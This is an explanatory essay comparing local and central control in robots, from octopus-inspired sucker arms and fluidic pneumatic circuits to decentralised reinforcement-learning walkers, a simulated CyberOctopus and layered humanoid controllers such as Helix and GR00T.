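New Atlas' *Octopus-like robo-arm thinks with its suckers to explore the ocean floor* describes a robot arm whose suckers use light to sense touch. Each sucker contains three small lights, each paired with a light detector. When an object presses on it, the sucker's silicone changes shape and reflects the light differently. The three detectors' readings together show how hard the object is pressing and from which side. The force readings are accurate to about 0.1 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 grams. The direction readings are off by about 8° on average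 and by less than 18° at worst. The sensors were still accurate after 300 uses.

The control has two layers. In the lower layer, a circuit in each sucker turns on suction as soon as it detects contact. The upper layer collects the direction of contact from all the suckers, calculates the object's location over about four seconds, and makes the arm curl up, curl down or rotate accordingly. It can also override the suckers. Since each sucker sends only a direction instead of its raw readings, the designers could add more suckers without overloading the connection.

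In underwater tests, the arm detected glass bottles and cups while it was moving and handled objects placed at different angles, including an artificial starfish. It could carry up to about 500 grams. It estimated the weight of an 85-gram object at 72.5 grams, about 15% too low. The objects had fairly simple shapes, and the team plans to try a wider range.

The robotic arm is more centralised than its publicity suggested. In IIT's *From the ocean, the robotic arm inspired by the octopus*, the study's first author, Emanuela Del Dottore, says that the arm reacts to contact "without relying on centralized control". That is true of the suction, but the same article describes a control system that coordinates the suckers with the movements of the whole arm, and the upper layer can overrule any sucker. The octopus leaves more of the grasp to local circuits than the robot does. Even a severed octopus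 arm can recruit neighbouring suckers, whereas the robot's upper layer has to bring the other suckers to the object.

Neither IIT nor New Atlas reports a test in which one controller read all ten suckers and switched on their suction. The test would be fairly easy to run on this arm, because the upper layer already receives signals from every sucker. If the arm grasped just as well with one controller, the local circuits would be saving bandwidth but not improving the grip.

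### Computing with flow and pressure

The IIT arm uses electronic circuits to respond to touch, while a team at the University of Bristol used the suction itself. When a pump draws air or water in through an open suction cup, the fluid flows freely and the pressure in the tube stays close to that of the surroundings. When the cup seals against an object, the flow stops and the pressure drops. If the same tube is connected to a soft actuator that bends when its pressure drops, the arm will curl towards whatever the cup has touched. The contact triggers the movement directly, without a sensor reading or a program.

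Yue, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Embodying soft robots with octopus-inspired hierarchical suction intelligence*, used local fluid circuits of this general kind to grip delicate objects gently and to wrap around objects of unknown shape. They also measured how the pressure in a suction cup changed over time, and from this alone they could tell whether the cup was touching something, whether it was in air or water, how rough the surface was and how hard something was pulling on it. For example, a rough surface lets fluid leak under the rim, so the pressure doesn't drop as far.

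The University of Bristol's *Handy octopus robot can adapt to its surroundings* says that the robot does all this "without needing a central computer". The grasping and curling may not need one, but something has to decode the pressure signal before the robot can classify a surface. The researchers themselves describe layered control like that of IIT's arm, in which the fluid circuits do most of the computation and send a small amount of information up to a "brain". The university reports no comparison with an electronic controller on the same robot, which would have shown how much computing the fluid circuits save and how much precision they lose.

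Fluids can also produce a rhythm. Some soft robots walk using a ring of soft valves and a steady supply of compressed air. In each valve, high pressure at the input bends a membrane that blocks the air supply to the output, so high input pressure gives low output pressure, and low input pressure gives high output pressure. Three of these valves connected in a ring never settle. When valve A's output is high, B's goes low, then C's goes high, which makes A's go low, and the change keeps travelling round the ring. If each output also inflates a leg, the legs move in turn.

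A robot like this needs a pump or an air hose, and its builder has to redo the plumbing to change its gait. In September 2026, Li, Tolley and Gravish (2026), in *Pneumatic neurons for soft robots enable inflate-and-fire networks for rhythmic motion*, described modules that avoid both problems by making their own pressure. Each module is a pouch containing a heater and a liquid that boils at 34 °C. When the heater is on, vapour inflates the pouch, which squeezes a folded plastic switch in the middle. The switch responds at two pressures:

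- At the lower one, it cuts the power to the previous module's heater. This is inhibition.
- At the higher one, it powers the next module's heater, which is excitation, and also its own, so that it stays on by itself. The researchers call this latching.

They model the pressure *P* in a module, as a fraction of its maximum, with

d*P*/d*t* = (*s* − *P*)/τ

where *s* is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off, and τ sets how fast the pressure changes. In their simulations, typical values of τ are 215 seconds for heating and 118 for cooling, and the two switching pressures are 0.21 and 0.28. We can use these to follow one handover, starting when module 1 reaches 0.28 and turns on the heater of module 2, which is cold:

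- After 51 seconds, module 2 reaches 0.21 and cuts the power to module 1. By then module 1 has risen to 0.43.
- Module 1 starts to cool, but it takes another 51 seconds to fall below 0.28, and until then it goes on powering module 2.
- Module 2 needs only 20 more seconds to reach 0.28. It then latches and turns on module 3.

The wave advances by one module about every 71 seconds. It would die out if module 1 cooled much faster, because module 1 would stop powering module 2 too early. Much slower cooling would leave module 1 still inflated when the wave came back round, and the ring would jam. The simulations show that all three connections are necessary. With excitation alone, every module in the ring ends up permanently on. Adding inhibition makes the wave fade away, and adding latching as well keeps it going.

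Li and colleagues attached legs to a ring of three modules, with claws that grip when a module inflates and slide when it deflates. The 18 cm long robot crawled 25 mm in six cycles over 95 minutes. It had no controller, clock or sensor, only a power supply. It is slow because the fluid has to boil and cool, and stronger heaters or a different fluid could speed it up.

The researchers also cut a ring of six modules in half while it was running. Both halves continued as separate rings of three, although the team had to restart one by squeezing a module by hand. A ring of four kept running with 500-gram weights on two of its modules, each about 21 times the 24-gram body weight. Its cycle lengthened from 632 to 848 seconds because the loaded modules were slower to switch off. Li and colleagues count this as adaptation without computation. The ring did respond to load, but they didn't show that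 the slower rhythm helps the robot.

Other disturbances stopped the rhythm. The wave died out in a freezer at −20 °C and when the researchers reduced the supply from 9 to 7.5 volts. On a hotplate at 60 °C, two of the three modules inflated and stayed inflated. When the team clamped one module of a ring of four, two waves formed and blocked each other. The ring stayed stuck after they removed the clamp, until they cooled one of the modules with a fan.

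They did not try a central controller on the ring, such as a timer that switches the heaters on in turn. A timer would not make the ring faster, because the fluid limits the speed, and it wouldn't help in the freezer if the modules couldn't get hot enough. But it would keep switching the heaters while a module was clamped, so the ring would probably not stay stuck after the clamp was removed. Cutting the ring in half, however, would leave one half without a timer.

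## Trained controllers and the layered designs of current robots

In simulation, researchers can easily compare central and local control on the same body by training it twice, once with a single policy for all its limbs and once with a separate policy for each limb.

Most of these policies learn by trial and error, like Gagliardi and Seminara's crawler, but use a neural network instead of a table. Training usually involves two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward will follow, and training makes actions more likely if they turn out better than the critic predicted. The robot doesn't need the critic after training, so the critic can use information that the actor will never have.

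### One network or one per leg

Schilling, Konen and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for a Distributed and Adaptive Locomotion Controller*, simulated a six-legged robot with three joints in each leg. In the central version, one network received 84 readings and commanded all 18 joints. In the local version, each leg had its own network, which received 42 readings and commanded that leg's three joints. Those readings covered the leg, the two neighbouring legs and their latest commands, and the orientation of the body. Each leg therefore had a fair amount of information about the others.

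The reward was the robot's average speed. This kind of training gives very uneven results, so the team trained each version 15 times from different random starting points. On flat ground the local version scored 657 on average and the central version 547, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.011). The local version also learned faster, reaching the central version's final average after 2,187 of the 5,000 training rounds.

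The best run used central control and scored 770, against 764 for the best local run, but eight of the ten best runs used local control. Local control seems to have made it easier to find a good way of walking, but doesn't seem to have raised the best score possible.

The team then tested the robots on ground they hadn't been trained on, with bumps up to 10 cm high. The local version scored 398 and the central version 334, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.102). Both versions kept about 61% of their score on flat ground. Schilling and colleagues had expected local control to adapt better, based on research on insects, but they acknowledge that they couldn't show it. They suggest this may be because the robots were rewarded only for speed, since fast-running animals seem to rely less on sensory feedback.

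### Why the local versions learned faster

*Decentralized control and local information* (Schilling, Melnik and colleagues, 2021) compared eight controller designs on a simulated four-legged robot with two joints in each leg. The designs ranged from a single network that sensed and controlled everything to a separate network for each leg that sensed only that leg and the body's height, orientation and velocity. All eight learned to walk about equally well on flat ground, but the single network needed three to eight times as much practice.

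Part of the reason was how the team divided the reward. The robot gained reward for speed and lost some for effort and for hitting the ground hard. If we leave out the penalty for hitting the ground, the central network's reward was

*R* = *v* − 0.5(*e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃ + *e*₄)

where *v* is the forward speed and *e*ᵢ measures the effort of leg *i*. In the designs with one network per leg, each leg received a quarter of the reward for speed and paid only for its own effort:

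*R*ᵢ = 0.25*v* − 0.5*e*ᵢ

Suppose the speed is 1, three legs each have an effort of 0.2, and the fourth wastes energy with an effort of 0.8. The central network receives a reward of 1 − 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.3, which doesn't show which leg is at fault. With the divided reward, the three efficient legs receive 0.15 each and the wasteful one receives −0.15, which is a clear signal to change that leg's network. Central networks often learned to stand still, which avoided the penalties, and some did little else for a long time.

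To separate the two effects, the team trained all the designs again with the same undivided reward. Networks that sensed only their own legs still learned quickly. Networks that also sensed both neighbouring legs learned nearly as slowly as the central network and performed slightly worse than it at the end of training. Fewer inputs and a clearer reward therefore both help. Neither requires a processor in each leg, since one computer can run four small networks and calculate four rewards.

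The four networks together also have more neurons than the central one, but this doesn't explain the difference, because the central network did worse when the team enlarged it.

In a later experiment, Schilling and colleagues trained four of the designs to walk at a set speed on increasingly uneven ground. They then tested them on bumpier ground than any in training. A robot that always moved at the right speed and paid no costs would score 1,000. These are the results at the faster of the two speeds, 2 metres per second:

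| Design | Score on flat ground | Score on new, bumpier ground | Energy cost on bumpier ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network for all legs | 372 | 126 | 9.8 |
| One network for each side | 619 | 166 | 7.9 |
| One network per leg, sensing only that leg | 577 | 148 | 8.0 |
| One network per leg, also sensing both neighbours | 591 | 274 | 6.7 |

Energy use is measured as power divided by the product of the robot's weight and speed. At 1 metre per second, the gaps between the designs were smaller. On the bumpier ground, the design with one network for each side scored 351, the one that sensed both neighbouring legs scored 343, the central one scored 308, and the one that sensed only its own leg scored 269.

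The central design was the only one trained with an undivided reward, so its poor results don't prove that central control is worse on rough ground. The bottom two rows of the table are a fairer comparison, since both designs had a reward for each leg. They suggest that a robot walks better on rough ground if each leg receives signals from its neighbours. The simulation had no signal delays, so it left out one of the main advantages that local control has in animals.

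### Limbs that send each other messages

If limbs do better with information about other limbs, a designer has to decide which limbs should exchange it. *One Policy to Control Them All* (Huang, Mordatch and Pathak, 2020) describes "shared modular policies", which put a copy of the same network in every limb. Each copy senses its own limb and exchanges messages, which are lists of 32 numbers, with the copies in the limbs directly attached to it. Training determines what the numbers convey.

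At every time step, messages travel through the body twice:

1. They first go from the tips of the limbs to the torso. Each limb combines its own readings with the messages from limbs further out, and passes the result inwards.
2. They then go from the torso back to the tips. Each limb combines its own earlier message with the one from the limb nearer the torso, sets its motor and sends a message outwards.

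The torso's network is identical to the others, but it can act as a centre because the first set of messages ends there, giving it information from the whole body. Huang and colleagues found that the torso's outgoing message went through a regular cycle as the simulated animal walked, and that the messages were similar when the animal's postures were similar. They describe this as centralised control emerging from decentralised parts.

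One study trained a single shared policy on many simulated bodies, including walkers with two to seven limbs. When messages passed between limbs in only one direction, walkers with four or more limbs learned to walk to some extent, but those with two or three learned nothing useful. With messages in both directions, all of them learned, and the policy also worked on bodies it had not been trained on. An ordinary single network trained on the same range of bodies did poorly.

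The modular design was useful for reusing a controller in different bodies, but its advantage disappeared when there was only one body to control. After a million steps of training on one walker, the ordinary network scored 3,593 and the modular policy scored 3,215. The modular policy worked about as well when its centre, where messages turned round, was the left foot instead of the torso, scoring 3,710. The modular scores varied by several hundred points between runs, so these differences mean little.

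In *My Body is a Cage* (2020), Kurin, Rocktäschel and colleagues questioned whether messages between limbs should follow the body's layout. They rewired the same modular policy so that every limb connected directly to one hub, and it performed just as well. Connecting the limbs in a line that ignored the body's shape made it perform worse, perhaps because messages lost information as they passed through more limbs.

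They then built Amorpheus, in which every limb can receive information directly from every other. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For each limb, the network gives all the limbs a relevance score and converts the scores into weights. If *s*ⱼ is the score of limb *j*, its weight is

*w*ⱼ = e^*s*ⱼ / (e^*s*₁ + e^*s*₂ + …)

If three limbs have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The scores change as the body moves. In one walker, an upper leg had more weight when it was closer to the ground.

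Amorpheus learned faster than the modular policy and reached higher scores. This seems to conflict with the finding that fewer inputs helped the four-legged robot. The difference may arise because a simple network needs practice to learn to ignore each irrelevant reading, while a transformer is better at selecting which readings to use. Long connections are also much less of a burden for a robot than for an animal. The result is therefore a reason not to copy the animal's wiring into a robot's software, but it doesn't suggest that the animal would be better off with different wiring.

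### Learning together and acting separately

A controller can be local in how it learns, in how it acts, or in both. In the four-legged robot of Schilling and colleagues, each leg's critic received the same limited readings as its actor, so the legs both learned from and acted on local information. Many researchers instead use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which the critics receive information from every limb or robot during training, but each actor uses only its own readings.

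Each controller has to learn while the others are changing, a problem that also slowed the crawler's suckers. The method addresses this with a critic that has information about what the other controllers are doing and can take their changes into account.

*Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport* (2025) shows how much the critic's information can matter. Several four-legged robots had to squeeze an object between them, lift it and carry it. When each robot's critic had only local information, learning was unstable and the robots failed to lift together. When the critics also received the other robots' readings, the group learned the task, and each robot could then act on its own readings alone. Legs that learn to walk may need less shared information, because one leg can improve the robot's speed a little even if the others are clumsy, whereas lifting fails unless all the robots lift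 at once.

The same approach works for the limbs of one robot. *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Jeon and Kim, 2025) describes a 25 kg humanoid with one policy for its ten leg joints and another for its eight arm joints. During training, each policy's critic received 76 readings from the whole body. The arm policy itself uses 41 readings and the leg policy 49, and neither receives the joint angles of the limbs the other controls.

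Both policies do receive the robot's angular momentum, a measure of how much the whole body is rotating, which depends on how every limb is moving. When a swinging leg starts to twist the body, the arm policy can detect the change and swing the arms the other way, without any signal from the leg joints. The policies are therefore less independent than they seem, because calculating the angular momentum requires combining readings from the whole body.

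Lee and colleagues report that separate policies learned more reliably and performed better than a single one. The robot also walked on rough ground and climbed stairs outside the simulation. But each policy had its own reward. The legs were rewarded for moving at the right speed, and the arms for controlling the body's rotation. As with the four-legged robot, clearer rewards may explain some of the improvement. The arms' reward did matter, because when the team removed it, the arms' movement caused higher peaks in the twisting force on the feet.

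A designer can also train the parts of a robot completely separately. In *Multi-Modal Decentralized Reinforcement Learning for Modular Reconfigurable Lunar Robots* (2025), wheels, steering limbs and gripping limbs each have their own trained policy, and the robot combines these policies when the modules join. A new arrangement of known modules therefore doesn't need a new policy for the whole body. The paper's aim was to show that such policies can work together, not that they outperform a central one.

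Other designers keep both training and action central. *Learning Multi-Agent Local Collision-Avoidance for Collaborative Carrying tasks with Coupled Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) proposes one policy for four-legged robots that are joined by the object they carry. Its baseline is a set of local policies that act 20 times a second, as the central policy does. The local policies trained with shared information, so the comparison is a good way to isolate the effect of acting on local information.

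Studies of trained controllers also conflict on whether local or central control copes better with failures. *Exploiting Local Observations for Robust Robot Learning* reports that local policies matched central ones on some tasks and coped better with disturbances and failed controllers. In Gagliardi and Seminara's crawler, central control coped better with failing suckers. Both results make sense. In a central network, a strange reading from one leg can disrupt the commands to all the others, and separate networks limit the damage. But a central network can also use readings from healthy parts to make up for a faulty one. The better choice probably depends on whether the fault mainly produces misleading signals or removes useful ones.

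### A simulated octopus with three levels of control

Shih, Naughton and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical control and learning of a foraging CyberOctopus*, split control by level as well as by limb. Their simulated octopus has soft, muscular arms, up to four of which it uses to gather food. Control has three levels:

- A central planner, which is a small neural network, receives the positions of nearby food. For each arm, it chooses between crawling one step and reaching for all the food within range.
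- An arm controller turns a reach into muscle activity. It is a network that takes the position of the food and the arm's current muscle activity, and calculates the activity that will bring the tip to the food.
- A local reflex deals with obstacles. When an arm touches one, all the muscles between that point and the tip relax. Towards the base, the lengthwise muscles on the side of the contact tighten and the others relax, which helps the arm to slip past.

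The arm controller typically missed by less than 1% of the arm's length, and worked more than 200 times as fast as the team's earlier method. The planner learned to make the octopus crawl until several pieces of food were within reach and then collect them together. With four arms and no obstacles, the octopus collected 88% of the food on average, compared with 38% when it followed a simple rule of reaching whenever food was in range.

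The team also trained a single network to map food positions directly to muscle activity. With one arm, this network did worse than every layered version, including one whose planner chose at random. With two arms, it did so badly that the team left it out of the comparison.

This result supports layered control less than it seems to, because the layered octopus started with an arm controller that could already reach accurately and a ready-made pattern for crawling, while the single network had to discover both. If the layered octopus can win with random planning, most of its advantage must come from those skills. A single network might do much better if it practised reaching first.

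The reflex gives clearer evidence, because the researchers added it and changed nothing else. Obstacles cut the food collected from 88% to 21%, as arms got stuck. Adding the reflex raised it to 67%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. The planner had been trained without obstacles and did not need retraining. Shih and colleagues did not test a planner trained with obstacles, which might have learned to avoid some of them, and their reflex signals travelled instantly.

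### Slow models above fast networks

Many current humanoids have layered control too, but mainly because their largest networks are slow. A vision-language model, which learns from huge numbers of images and texts, can relate an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" to what the cameras show. A vision-language-action model does this and also produces movements. These models have billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, and take a noticeable fraction of a second to calculate one output.

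Eight updates a second is too slow to control a hand directly. At that rate, a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 12.5 cm between commands, compared with 5 mm at 200 updates a second.

In February 2025, the robotics company Figure introduced Helix, a control system with two networks. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters runs seven to nine times a second and summarises the scene and the instruction as a list of numbers. A much smaller network, with 80 million parameters, uses the latest summary, new camera images and joint readings to control the whole upper body 200 times a second. Helix 02, introduced in January 2026, extended the fast network's control to the legs and added a third network below it, which handles balance and runs 1,000 times a second.

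Other companies made similar choices. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from March 2025, the vision-language model ran at 10 updates a second and the movement network at 120. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, from the same month, ran its large model in a data centre and a smaller network on the robot. Together they controlled the robot at 50 steps a second.

In the notation for layered control, an octopus arm is close to *a*ᵢ = πᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *g*), with many small circuits that each use mostly their own readings. The fast network in Helix follows *a* = π(*o*, *g*), a single policy that takes the goal from the slow model and commands every joint it controls. The humanoid divides control by time scale, and the octopus also divides it by place. If the humanoid's left hand touches something unexpected, the reading goes to the same network that controls the right hand, whereas when an octopus's sucker touches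 something, the nearby nerve cord can respond before the brain receives the signal.

Humanoids have some control in the joints. In Lee and colleagues' robot, the arm and leg policies set target positions 100 times a second, and a simple controller for each joint adjusts the motor 1,000 times a second to reach those positions. This local feedback loop couldn't recruit a neighbouring joint or override a command to grip something.

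Layers can run at the same speed and divide the work by body part and task. In *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control* (2026), several humanoids lift and carry an object together. On each robot, one policy sets the positions of the arm joints and sends target values for walking speed, turning speed and body height to a second policy, which controls the legs. Both run 50 times a second. The researchers trained the leg policy first and left it unchanged while the arm policy learned, so the robot didn't have to learn to walk and carry at the same time.

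### Local circuits or one large policy

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that robots should have more local control than this. The report came out of an August 2025 workshop for neuroscientists and AI researchers. It points out that animals have feedback loops at every level of movement control, while most robots have stiff bodies and a single control system. The robots' design makes their movements easier to calculate, but they use more energy and are less flexible.

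They propose layered control with a middle level that would turn goals from above into actions that suit the situation. Local controllers might remove the need for some difficult calculations, such as finding the joint angles needed to place a hand at a given point. The central system would then mainly coordinate. They also want engineers to design the body and the controller together, using springs, soft materials and artificial muscles to handle some of the control.

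Engineers can prove limits on what some traditional controllers will do, but this is very hard for a large neural network. Partly for safety, therefore, Fellous and colleagues expect a mixture, with provable methods at the lower levels and trained networks above. A lower level could, for example, limit the force of a grip whatever the upper level commanded. For this to work, the lower level must be able to override the upper one, but it need not be located in the hand.

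The report argues that vision-language-action models are "not a silver bullet for robotics" because they work in separate turns, while a robot has to act continuously. It also describes them as expensive to train, tied to particular hardware and too unpredictable for physical contact. A fast network below the language model addresses much of the first objection but not the others. The report bases its recommendations on how animals work and on the participants' experience with robots, and it doesn't compare a robot built according to them with a conventional one.

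There is also a good case for a single large policy, and the most important argument is probably the training data. When a person guides a robot through a task, the recording contains the camera images, the instruction and the movements of every joint. A large network can learn from all of it, and from recordings of thousands of other tasks. A network that sensed only the left arm would find this harder, because the arm may start in the same position whether the task is to reach for a cup or open a drawer. It would need a goal signal from elsewhere, which someone would have to design or train another network to produce.

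A single policy is also simpler to train, because there is only one network to improve and no need to divide the reward or coordinate several learners. In trial-and-error learning, this simplicity can cause problems, as it did when the four-legged robot stood still to save effort. It matters less when the network learns by copying examples, because each example shows what every joint should do.

A single policy is also well suited to coordinating the whole body. A humanoid that lifts a heavy box has to lean back, bend its knees and tighten its grip at the same time, and each of these actions changes the forces on the others. Amorpheus did better when every limb could use information from every other limb. The best run with the six-legged robot used a central controller, though its lead was narrow.

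Most of these arguments concern how a robot chooses and coordinates its movements, while the best evidence for local control in this section, the CyberOctopus's reflex, concerns what happens when an arm hits something. A robot could have both a large policy and local reflexes. The CyberOctopus's reflex worked under a planner that had trained without it, so it may be possible to add local circuits below a large policy without retraining it. But the two could work against each other, for example if a reflex loosens a grip and the policy, which has no information about the reflex, responds by squeezing harder.
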